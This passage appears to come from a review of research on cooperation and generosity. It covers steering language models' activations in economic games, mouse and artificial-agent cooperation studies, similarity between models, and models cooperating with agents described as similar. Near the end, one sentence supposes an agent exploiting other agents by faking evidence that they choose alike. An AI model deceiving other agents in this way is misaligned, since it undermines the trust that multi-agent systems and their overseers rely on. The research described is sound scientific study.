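If the features represent something general, they should also change choices outside the dictator game. Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 labelled features into one steering direction per layer, weighting each feature by the difference in its strength between the generous and selfish prompts. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model, given no persona, played other games.

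In the trust game, an investor sends part of $100 to another player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the other player may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with the direction added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the direction also increased contributions to a public good, offers in the ultimatum game, and giving in dictator games where each dollar was worth 25 cents or $4 to the recipient. Subtracting it reduced these amounts in every case.

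The unsteered results make a general concern for others look less likely. The model gave away 46.4% of its money in the dictator game, where nothing could come back, but only 16.4% when each dollar sent was tripled for the other player and some might be returned. Even an investor who expected nothing back and only wanted both players to end up equal would send $25, leaving each with $75. The model's near-even split therefore seems specific to the dictator game.

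The ultimatum game also raises doubt about whether the "generous" direction represents altruism. When the model had to state the lowest offer it would accept, adding the direction made it demand more. A player who cared more about the other person should demand less, because rejecting an offer leaves both with nothing. Insistence on fair shares would explain the result better than altruism.

A tendency to write larger numbers would produce the same results. In each of these games, the generous or fair answer is the larger number, and all nine pairs of prompts used to find the features asked for the amount going to the other player. Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude a general effect on numbers with three trick questions. One asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering hardly changed the answers. This is evidence against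 a direction that alters every number, but these questions have a correct answer (here $1), whereas the model is free to choose how to divide money. A sharper test would be to ask how much of the $100 the model would keep. A generosity direction should lower that number, while a direction that favours larger numbers should raise it.

### Altruism and selfishness may not be opposites

*Persona Vectors in Games* derives a vector for altruism from moral dilemmas instead of games. Sun and Zhang used 50 dilemmas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five instructions that favoured helping others and five that favoured self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic the answers were, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the ratings matched the instructions. They averaged Qwen's layer 20 activations over each answer,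 then subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one to get the vector.

Steering Qwen along this direction raised its average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55. It also made the model cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the direction came from dilemmas, not games. Steering the other way worked poorly. In both the dictator and ultimatum games, weak negative steering lowered gifts slightly, but stronger negative steering raised them again.

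A $15 gift can fall by at most $15, which could explain why negative steering had a small effect but not why gifts rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. They found that instructions to be selfish barely changed Qwen's ratings or its position along the altruism direction, so that direction may mainly capture what the altruistic instructions added.

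A simplified example shows why subtracting such a direction needn't make a model selfish. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, which are (0, 0) both by default and under selfish instructions, and (4, 0) under altruistic instructions. The altruism direction is then (4, 0). Adding it to the default activations gives the same result as altruistic instructions, but subtracting it gives (−4, 0), which no instruction produced. If more selfish behaviour corresponds to (0, 3), the subtraction has increased the model's distance from that point from 3 to 5.

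In Llama-3.1-8B, the generous instruction had little effect. The two directions may therefore represent different things, even though both studies describe them in terms of altruism. Llama's direction mostly separates selfish play from an even-handed default, while Qwen's separates altruistic answers from a selfish default.

The asymmetry in Qwen does not hold for every model. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) built a steering direction from prompts that described the model as either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". They derived it from a dictator game disguised as currency trading, then applied it to the ordinary game. In Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, steering one way moved offers towards zero, and steering the other way moved them towards half. Gemma 3, which gave nothing by default, needed extreme steering to make more equal offers.

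These results could be consistent if fairness and self-interest are opposite ends of one axis and self-sacrifice lies on another. Steering Llama and Cook's models towards fairness brought them to an even split, whereas Qwen went past it, to $55. Researchers could test this by extracting all three directions from the same model and comparing them.

Psychologists measure generosity in people on a single scale, social value orientation, but the scale only summarises choices about dividing money. Selfish and generous people score differently on it whether one mental process or several produced their choices. Qwen's gifts also fit on a single scale, from $0 to $100, even if the activations behind them don't lie on one line. The difference between the human scale and Qwen's activations is therefore not evidence that generosity is organised differently in models and people. Testing that would also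 require measuring the processes behind people's choices.

### Sounding forgiving

Sun and Zhang used the same method to find a direction for forgiveness, which they defined as giving second chances and being willing to restore broken trust. They tested it on eight situations in which the model could respond to a partner's past behaviour. In one, a partner in the trust game had returned nothing last time. In another, someone had taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make them lose $15.

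Positive steering made Qwen's answers sound more forgiving in every situation, according to GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, but its actions became less forgiving in the trust games, the punishment game and a game in which it chose a partner. In the trust games without steering, Qwen tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and mention what it might gain by investing. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious first step of around $30. GPT-4.1-mini rated this language as highly forgiving, even though Qwen sent less money than it did without steering.

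The way the researchers built the direction may explain the gap. They used whole answers to written dilemmas that the judge had rated as forgiving or unforgiving, so the direction could easily reflect how forgiving advice sounds. Talk of repairing trust also emphasizes that someone broke it, which is a reason to send less. The same judge then rated the results, so any bias it has toward warm language could have affected both stages. The amounts of money are better evidence, though GPT-4.1-mini also extracted these from the answers.

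Steering along the altruism direction also changed the model's ratings more than its behavior. In a game where the model had caused another player to lose $100 and could make amends, strong steering tripled its altruism ratings but raised its payments by only half. Negative steering changed its vocabulary more than its giving. In the dictator game, it increased the model's use of the word "utility" from 0.2 to 1.5 times per answer, but at that strength the model's gifts had started to rise again.

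### Expecting altruism from others

People may cooperate because they are generous or because they expect their partner to cooperate. Sun and Zhang tested whether Qwen represents these two motives separately. They built another direction from instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic about other people's altruism, and rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what the other player would do for it.

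The direction for expected altruism changed these predictions more than the direction for the model's own altruism did, and more consistently as intended. The result for forgiveness was similar. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own behaviour and its expectations of others partly separately.

This is only half the evidence needed to show that the two directions are separate. Their comparison covers predictions, but a full test would also check whether the own-altruism direction changes the model's giving more than the expectation direction does. The steering strengths may not be comparable either, because the researchers didn't rescale the directions to the same length, so the same setting could push the model further along one than the other. If the directions are separate, researchers could use them to test the label effects described earlier by checking whether the word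 "Cooperate" moves a model along the direction for its own generosity or the one for what it expects of its partner.

### From defecting to cooperating

Steering autoencoder features can also change how a model plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) called cooperating "green" and defecting "blue". Each model chose its fourth-round move after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds. Chojnacki steered one feature at a time, trying 2,339 in Gemma-2B and running similar searches in two other small models. The table shows the average probability of defecting, in per cent.

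| Feature | Model | No steering | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sacrifice" | Gemma-2B | 55 | 22 | 69 |
| "Good faith" or "bad faith" | Llama-3-8B | 70 | 47 | 75 |

Chojnacki reports that the good-faith feature lowers defection by 28 points, measured as the difference between adding the feature and subtracting it. Compared with the unsteered model, adding it lowered defection by 23 points. Its effect was also more consistent than that of the "sacrifice" feature. As the steering strength increased, defection moved almost entirely in one direction within each of the 64 histories, whereas with "sacrifice" it usually changed direction.

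These features seem well suited to the game, but Chojnacki picked them from a search that also found features with no obvious connection to cooperation. The cooperative option was named "green", so features for the words "green" and "blue" had large effects, as expected. A feature for the environment also had a large effect, and subtracting it made models defect more. Chojnacki calls this feature unexpected, but "green" is also a common word for environmental causes. Swapping the two colours would show whether the feature affects cooperation or just the choice of the word "green". A feature for "trust" sounds more relevant than any of these, but it made almost no difference. The model defected 47% of the time with it added and 50% with it subtracted.

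### Defaults that depend on the prompt

All these experiments compare a steered model with its default behavior, which is unstable. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, warn that slight changes to a prompt can significantly alter models' decisions. The table shows average giving in dictator games without instructions to be generous or selfish. The average for Ji Ma's study is calculated from the numbers of gifts it reports, and those for Mistral come from a statistical model of its offers.

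| Player | Source | Share given |
|---|---|---|
| People | Many experiments | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ji Ma | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | *Persona Vectors in Games* | 15% |
| Gemma 3 | Cook and colleagues | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, advising a player | Cook and colleagues | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, addressed as a player | Cook and colleagues | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, told to take a player's role | Cook and colleagues | 51% |

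Mistral Small 3.2 could appear selfish, human-like or more generous than people, depending on how the prompt described its role. The two Llama figures come from the same model. In *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025), Ji Ma gave the Llama model an age and a gender, told it whether it would meet the recipient, and described the choice as either giving or taking money. Its average gift of 32% is close to people's, but it gave exactly half in 65% of usable trials and nothing in the other 35%. Ma also discarded 43% of the trials because the model got the final payoffs wrong.

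Ma looked for the direction that separates giving half from giving nothing. It lined up almost perfectly with the direction that separates the "give" wording from the "take" wording. Ma concludes that the wording dominates the model's decision. That could be right, but the design would produce some of this overlap anyway, because the model gave more often under the "give" wording, so more of the trials that ended in a gift used that wording.

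Ma then tried to strengthen or weaken the effect of the model's assigned gender, using 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength. In 17% of them, female and male personas differed significantly in how often they gave, and the female personas nearly always gave more often. But this effect was unrelated to the strength of the steering or to whether Ma added or subtracted the gender direction. Repeating the experiment without steering could have produced a similar result. Female personas already gave slightly more often in the unsteered trials, and if that small difference is real, about one repeat in five would find it significant by the usual standard. The part of the gender direction that Ma injected was also very small, so it may have done nothing.

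Ma does not claim that the model works like a person, and the other steering experiments give little reason to think so. Most of their directions come from telling a model what sort of character to be, whereas people in a dictator game bring their own inclinations. The features and directions also come from models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, none of them a current leading model. Steering could bring a model's average gift to the human average of 28%, by lowering Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% or raising Qwen 2.5-7B's from 15%. But the experimenter would have chosen that match, so it would not be evidence that the model decides how much to give the way people do.

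## Animal brains and artificial agents in the same cooperative task

Steering experiments can show how a model's activations affect its choices, but not whether a brain works in a similar way. Testing that requires recordings from both during comparable tasks. A laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) made such recordings in two studies, but used mice and small networks trained from scratch rather than people and language models.

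Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, placed two thirsty mice on either side of a transparent, perforated divider. Each compartment had a port for the mouse to poke with its nose at one end and a water port at the other. Both mice got water if they poked within a set time of each other, and neither did if only one poked. Over 30 daily sessions, the researchers shortened the window from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75.

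Two mice that poke often will sometimes coincide by luck. To estimate how often, the researchers cut one mouse's record into stretches, shuffled their order and compared the result with the other mouse's real pokes. After training, 76% of the 38 pairs coordinated better than this chance level. The researchers then changed what the mice could see or earn:

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
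| Opaque divider | The mice could no longer see each other | Fewer matched pokes, more lone ones |
| Separate rewards | Each mouse got water for any poke | Coordination no better than chance |
| One-sided reward | One mouse got water for any poke, the other only for matching it | Coordination no better than chance |

The opaque divider test shows that the mice relied on information about their partner and had not just learned to poke a fixed time after drinking. In the one-sided condition, the first mouse could have helped its neighbour by waiting but had nothing to gain from it, and the pair never learned to coordinate. In another test, the researchers let one trained mouse drink freely beforehand, and it then poked much less, which left its thirsty partner without water. The mice seem to have cooperated to get water for themselves, so the task measures coordination rather than generosity.

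### Signals in the mouse brain

Successful mice developed the habits of approaching their partner's side of the chamber, waiting near the poke port until the partner arrived, and touching noses through the divider just before poking. During the task, Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 pairs of mice. Earlier work on primates had linked this region, towards the front of the brain, to predicting what others will do.

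Some neurons were active during approach, waiting or nose contact. Others tracked how far the mouse or its partner was from the poke port. With the opaque divider in place, the share of neurons tracking the mouse's own position fell by 23%, while the share tracking the partner's fell by 76%. The partner-tracking neurons were therefore responding to the partner, not just to movements of the mouse's own that usually coincided with the partner's.

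Mice with more of these partner-tracking neurons cooperated more successfully, while the number of neurons tracking a mouse's own position was unrelated to success. The number of partner-tracking neurons accounted for only about 18% of the variation in success. This relationship is also less certain than it would be with 34 independent mice, because the two mice in a pair share every success.

The researchers distinguished two decisions that a mouse makes near the port. It should "hold" if its partner is still far away and "proceed" if its partner is arriving too. A classifier could tell the two decisions apart, and each from the corresponding mistake, using the combined activity of many neurons recorded between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds before a poke. Both decisions became more common with training, but this is partly because the researchers counted them only in successful trials, so pairs that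 succeeded more often would usually have more of them.

### The same task for artificial agents

The artificial version used an 8-by-8 grid, with a barrier down the middle and one agent on each side. The agents had to reach their poke squares within two time steps of each other and then go to their water squares. After each success, these squares moved at random, so the agents couldn't succeed by repeating a fixed route.

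A recurrent network with 256 units controlled each agent. Such a network carries its activations over from one time step to the next, which gives it a memory. If *x* is the current input and *h* the list of activations, then

*h*(now) = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *W*₂*h*(one step earlier) + *b*),

where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. The network converts *h* into probabilities for five actions: moving in one of four directions or standing still. Its input included the positions of both agents and both poke squares.

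The two agents shared no parameters. They first learned to poke and drink separately, then trained together for another 4,000 rounds of learning. In this second phase, each was trained to maximise

reward = 4 × (successes) − 0.5 × (lone pokes) − 0.1 × (other steps).

Jiang and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents. The agents learned to coordinate with their partners and, after some practice with a range of partners, could also coordinate with unfamiliar agents. The table lists the main parallels with the mice.

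| | Mice | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Increased with training and was more common before successes | Agents stood still or backed away while the partner was far from its port |
| Partner's position | The signal was stronger before a poke than while drinking, and mostly disappeared when the mice couldn't see each other | Explained more of the network's activity after cooperative training than before it |
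| Hold and proceed | A classifier could distinguish them from the activity of many neurons | Individual units tracked the positions that call for each decision |

In the mice, the partner signal weakened when the researchers removed their view of the partner. The agents received their partner's coordinates in both phases of training, but used them more once their reward depended on the partner. The agents' result is therefore better evidence that learning to cooperate strengthens the signal.

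The agents also learned to value their partner's actions. Each network chose actions and estimated how much reward was still to come. After cooperative training, this estimate rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was within two steps of its own poke square and could still arrive in time.

### Silencing neurons and units

Jiang and colleagues silenced neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex with a drug to test whether the region matters for cooperation. The mice succeeded less often and spent less time waiting, but were as sociable as before in a separate test. The researchers also used light to silence the neurons for one second at a time. Silencing them just before a poke lowered the success rate, but silencing them just after a poke had no effect on later trials.

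These methods silenced neurons of all kinds in the region, so the results show that the region contributes to cooperation, but not that the partner-tracking neurons do. The researchers say the role of those neurons remains to be tested.

The researchers could remove chosen units from the agents. They defined hold units as those whose activity rises with the gap between the partner's distance from its port and the agent's own, and proceed units as those most active when both distances are small. If the agent is 1 step away and the partner is 6, the gap is 5 and hold units are active. If both are 1 step away, the gap is 0 and proceed units are active instead. The researchers zeroed up to 40 units of one kind and let the agents play.

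Removing either the proceed units or the hold units reduced the number of successes. Without proceed units, the agents poked 73% less often. Without hold units, they poked about as often as before but made more lone pokes. Removing random units had little effect, even when those units accounted for the same share of the network's activity as the proceed or hold units.

The result for hold units is more convincing than the one for proceed units, because agents without hold units could still poke and had lost only their timing. Proceed units may have a less social role, since a unit that is active when both agents are near their ports could simply help the agent reach its own port. Removing the same units from an agent that earns rewards for poking alone would show whether they matter only when there is a partner to coordinate with.

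### Did the task leave room for another solution?

In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, senior author Weizhe Hong says that the parallels suggest "fundamental computational principles underlying cooperation". A simpler explanation is that the task can hardly be solved without keeping track of the partner. The partner's port moves after every success, so an agent can't know when its partner will arrive unless it has information about where the partner is. Agents trained without this information learned to drink but never to cooperate. Any network that succeeds must therefore represent something about its partner, whether or not it resembles a brain in other respects.

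The scoring rule also favours waiting. An agent loses 0.1 for each step it stands still, but it loses 0.5 and earns nothing if it pokes too early. An agent that maximises its reward will learn to wait for a partner who is several steps away, just as a mouse learns that poking alone brings no water.

A similarity that the task doesn't require would be stronger evidence for common principles. Jiang and colleagues mainly show that both systems contain the same kinds of information. Representational similarity analysis could also test whether situations that produce similar neural activity in mice produce similar activations in agents. If networks can solve the task with differently organised activations, but trained agents consistently develop the organisation found in mice, it would be harder to attribute the similarity to the task.

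*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same task, describes one feature of that organisation. In the mouse brain, activity related to the mouse itself and activity related to its partner form separate patterns, and the partner's location is represented relative to the mouse's own. The dissertation also describes artificial agents that view their surroundings from their own position and have two attention heads. During training, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the environment, without being assigned these roles. These agents handled new social situations better than agents with a single head. This suggests that the mouse's way of organising information is useful, but the agents' designers had built part of it in.

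The larger difficulty for a comparison with human cooperation is that a mouse in this task can't gain by letting its partner down. With payoffs of 1 for water and 0 for none, the situation at the ports looks like this:

| | Partner pokes | Partner doesn't poke |
|---|---|---|
| **You poke** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You don't poke** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff in every outcome, so the correlation between their payoffs is +1, compared with about −0.69 in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. In a stag hunt, a player who doubts its partner can hunt hare alone, but in this task a player gains nothing by acting alone. A mouse has to judge when its partner will act, but not whether the partner might exploit it. We therefore can't use the hold and proceed signals to learn how a brain or a network represents trust, temptation or betrayal.

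### Activity shared by two partners

The laboratory's second study, *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), examined what two interacting brains have in common. Pairs of unfamiliar mice interacted freely for 20 minutes while the researchers recorded neurons simultaneously in both animals' dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, another region involved in social behaviour.

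They then looked for patterns of activity in one brain that rose and fell together with patterns in the other. Let *X* be a table of the first mouse's activity, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment, and *Y* the same for the second mouse. Each neuron's activity is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the tables gives the covariance of every neuron in one brain with every neuron in the other, up to a constant factor, and a standard method called singular value decomposition splits the result into matching pairs of patterns:

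*XY*ᵀ = *W*₁*ΔW*₂ᵀ.

Each column of *W*₁ is a pattern across the first mouse's neurons, and the corresponding column of *W*₂ is its partner pattern in the second mouse. The numbers in *Δ* measure how strongly each pair of patterns varies together.

Suppose that we record two neurons in each mouse at four moments:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse 1, neuron A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
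| Mouse 1, neuron B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mouse 2, neuron C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mouse 2, neuron D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying A by C at each moment and adding the results gives 4. Every other pairing across the two brains gives 0. The shared part therefore consists of A in the first mouse and C in the second, which is half of the activity in each. The activity of B is unique to the first mouse, and that of D to the second. In real recordings, a shared pattern usually combines many neurons with different weights.

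Some patterns will match by chance, so the researchers also shifted one mouse's recording in time by thousands of random amounts, and kept only pairs of patterns that matched better than nearly all the shifted versions. About 30% of the activity of inhibitory neurons, which dampen other cells, was shared between the two mice, compared with about 5% for excitatory neurons. When a solid divider separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared patterns.

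Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact* raises a common objection to such findings, which is that two brains may be in step just because both are seeing or hearing the same thing. Moving in step could have a similar effect, but Zhang, Phi and colleagues found that it explained only part of the shared activity. Some of the activity reflected things the partner was doing that the mouse itself was not.

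### Sharing without cooperating

Shared activity of this kind was strongest in the mice that fought, so it is not a sign of cooperation. Time spent attacking accounted for about 68% of the variation between pairs in how much of their inhibitory neurons' activity was shared. The researchers suggest that fighting animals pay closer attention to each other.

The main artificial task was also a contest. A chaser agent earned rewards for running into an explorer agent, and the explorer earned rewards for visiting new squares. As they learned, their networks developed shared patterns too. Agents that had no reason to interact developed almost no shared patterns, even when the researchers let them see each other, so a common view of the grid can't explain the result.

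To test whether the shared patterns affected the chaser's behavior, the researchers removed the ten strongest from its activations before it chose each action. This is like setting a language model's activations to zero along ten directions. The chaser then caught the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of other activity had no significant effect.

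UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* presents this as direct evidence that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions", but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The shared patterns in the chaser's network carried information about what the explorer was doing, and a chaser without that information would chase badly whether or not the two networks were synchronised. Testing the synchrony itself would require disrupting the timing between the networks without removing either agent's information about the other.

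Zhang, Phi and colleagues also found shared patterns in three further tasks, one of which includes a temptation to defect. In this task, the Coins game, a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. If each agent takes one coin of its own colour, both gain 1 point, whereas if each takes one of the other's colour, both end up with 1 − 2 = −1. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gains by taking the other's coins, although both do better if neither does.

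Agents trained by the standard method usually take every coin they can reach, so researchers have to train them specially to cooperate. This makes Coins a better setting than the nose-poke task for finding what distinguishes a cooperative network. Researchers could compare agents that leave their partner's coins alone with agents that take them, when both kinds can see the partner equally well. A signal found only in the cooperative agents couldn't be explained by the need to track the partner.

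### Human brains and language models

Comparisons between language models and human brains have used other tasks. *Centaur* (2024) describes a version of the open language model Llama that its developers trained further on a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. They then tested whether this training, which used no brain data, had made the model's activations more like human brain activity.

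Researchers tested how well the activations of two models, Centaur and the original Llama, predicted activity in human brain scans. They fitted a regression for each brain region, using scans of people reading sentences and of people doing the "two-step task", in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice that may bring a reward. Centaur's activations consistently predicted brain activity better than Llama's did.

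The two-step task has no other player, so the result is not evidence about cooperation. It also shares a weakness with probes. Both the person's brain and a model that makes similar choices have to keep track of what the person has recently chosen and won, and a regression can pick up this shared information even if the two systems use it differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that models like Centaur resemble human thinking at most in function, not in structure. It adds that if the extra training barely changed the layers most likely to hold abstract information, the claim of closer alignment with the brain would be hard to defend.

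Other studies compare more models or use more detailed recordings, but they don't involve cooperation either. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at natural images, and found that better-performing models resembled the brain more. *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* recorded neurons in people playing a risk-taking game in which the expected reward depends on the size of a balloon. Their neural activity followed patterns over time similar to those in the more successful group of artificial agents trained on the game.

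Research on conversation comes closest, because a speaker and a listener have to adjust to each other. According to the review *Speech Neurophysiology in Realistic Contexts* (2025), language models' activations for each word in context can capture how a listener's brain activity aligns with the speaker's, word by word. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares language models with the neural patterns shared by people telling stories and people listening to them. But this alignment may not be specific to cooperation, since people also have to understand each other to bargain, argue or lie. The 2025 review lists deception among the behaviors linked to synchrony between brains, and synchrony in mice was strongest during fights. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)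 applies the idea of synchrony to pairs of language models, but compares the models with each other and not with brains.

None of these comparisons involves a choice between cooperating and defecting. A direct test would scan people while they play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and stag hunts, and record a language model's activations as it reads the same games. The experimenter would vary the payoffs, the labels and the partner's past moves separately. If a brain region and the model both grouped the games by whether the partner could be trusted, that would be a similarity the nose-poke task could not test for, because the mice never had a reason to distrust their partners.

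## Cooperation between AI models

Researchers can more easily find out whether two players represent things alike when both are language models, because they can record everything each model computes. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared the representations of 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model play cooperative games with every other model and with a copy of itself, 276 pairs in all, and tested whether models with more similar activations worked together better.

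### Measuring how alike two models are

Potter and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks in 2019. Like representational similarity analysis, it works even if the two models have different numbers of layers and activations. Both models read the same texts, and the researchers record the activations at the last token. Let *X* be the first model's table, with a row for each text and a column for each number in the activations, and *Y* the second model's. After subtracting each column's average,

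CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top of the fraction is large if numbers in one model rise and fall with numbers in the other. The bottom rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that two tiny models read four sentences:

| | Happy, about cats | Happy, about dogs | Sad, about cats | Sad, about dogs |
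|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, first number | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Model 1, second number | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Model 2, only number | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Here *X*ᵀ*Y* has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. The denominator is √(4² + 4²) × 4, or about 22.6, which gives a CKA of 0.71. Both models distinguish happy from sad, but only model 1 also separates cats from dogs. A third model that recorded only the animal would score 0.71 with model 1 and 0 with model 2.

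Potter and colleagues calculated CKA for every pair of layers and averaged the results. Because a model's early layers differ from its late ones, even two copies of the same model score below 1. On Wikipedia texts, the scores ranged from 0.92 for Phi-4 and its copy to 0.106 for two sizes of Gemma 3. Models from the same family usually scored higher than the Gemma pair, but that pair shows that being in the same family doesn't guarantee similar activations.

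### Similar pairs score higher

The table shows how much better the most similar pair should do than the least similar pair, according to the researchers' statistical model. The first figure is published, and the others are calculated from the published slopes.

| Game | What the pair has to do | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word | 66% more correct guesses |
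| Public good | Contribute to a pot that grows by 30% and is split equally | about 27% more money |
| Divide a dollar | Demand shares that add up to no more than $1 | about 24% more money |
| Number guessing | Name a number close to two thirds of the pair's average | about 4% higher score |

Only the public goods game is a social dilemma. A contributor gets back 65 cents of each dollar, so a player always earns more in a single round by keeping the money. In the word game, both models share the goal of a correct guess, and similar models may do well just because they make the same associations. If the secret word starts with "a" and the hint is "fruit", it helps if both models associate "fruit" more strongly with "apple" than with "apricot". The strongest result is therefore about understanding a partner rather than resisting the temptation to exploit one.

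A capable model might raise its partners' scores and also happen to resemble many other models. To allow for this, the researchers fitted

outcome = *α* + *β* × CKA + (first model's tendency) + (second model's tendency) + chance,

so that *β* measures only what similarity adds. They also checked several other explanations. Similarity still predicted cooperation after they accounted for differences in the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. It also did so when they controlled for model size, a shared family, a shared tokenizer and whether the partner was an identical copy. In the public goods and dollar games, it mattered even after they controlled for how far apart the two models' choices were. In the number game it did not, probably because that game has a single equilibrium, in which both players say 0.

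Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted the results best. Early layers have incorporated little of the context, so at the last token they mostly reflect individual words. Potter and colleagues suggest that similar models share a basic understanding of words and their meanings. The texts came from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and a set of factual questions, none of which describes a cooperative situation. The results therefore don't show that successful pairs represent cooperation or defection in similar ways.

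The design is also correlational. Models with similar activations may have learned from much the same data, which could improve their joint play in ways that CKA doesn't capture. An experimenter could test the causal claim by training a copy of one model until its activations become less similar to its partner's, then checking whether the pair's scores fall.

Potter and colleagues compare their result with studies of people. Friends' brains respond more similarly to videos than strangers' brains do, and people whose brain activity is more closely synchronised tend to cooperate better. The video studies are the closer parallel because CKA also compares two systems' separate responses to the same material. CKA is practical for someone assembling a team of models because it doesn't require the models to play games, but the researchers tested only open models, and none was a current leader.

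### When models are told that they are alike

The models in that study weren't told how similar they were. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, from August 2026, gave nine models a similarity score before a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt said, for example, that the other agent's decision-making was 70% similar, and told the model to maximise its own points. The options had neutral labels, so the word "Cooperate" can't explain the results. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected.

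| Model | Response as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at 60% to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never above that |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Chose at random throughout, with a slow rise in cooperation |

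There is an argument for switching. In this version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the partner gets 0. Suppose that the partner makes the same choice as you with probability *s* and otherwise cooperates with probability *p*. Your average payoffs are:

cooperating: 2*s* + (1 − *s*) × 2*p*

defecting: *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 + 2*p*)

The difference is 2*s* − 1, so cooperating earns more if *s* is above one half, whatever *p* is.

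The argument is controversial because your choice doesn't cause your partner's. It holds under evidential decision theory, since your own choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. Under causal decision theory, only what your choice causes matters, so defecting is the better choice even against an exact copy. GPT-5.4 mini's written reasoning tended to follow the causal argument, while several other models explicitly calculated the 50% threshold.

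Tests with different payoffs support the idea that some models do this calculation. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and a lone defector's to 6, the threshold fell to 20%. With payoffs of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then nearly always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned the partner's welfare, so they seem to have cooperated to earn more points for themselves.

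But the models were poor at judging whether a score was informative. Some prompts said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a partner will choose. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when such a score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the problem, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

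People respond to irrelevant similarities too. The paper cites a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. Sharing a birthday with a stranger doesn't help predict the stranger's choice, so people may just like those who resemble them. Human participants haven't played this game with the same percentages, so it is unclear whether they would switch at a threshold as the models did.

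*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) tested separately how similarity and identity affect cooperation, using seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy whose choices were also correlated. A designer who wants agents to cooperate can therefore give them reliable evidence that they tend to choose alike, without having to use the same model for all of them. An agent could exploit the others by faking this evidence, so someone has to verify it.

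### One defector in the pair

Models can also learn about a partner from its moves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their four open models in all twelve combinations of first and second player. Each pair played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving one-word answers. When two different larger models played each other, both cooperated in every round. When any of the larger models played Llama-3-8B, the pair almost always defected.

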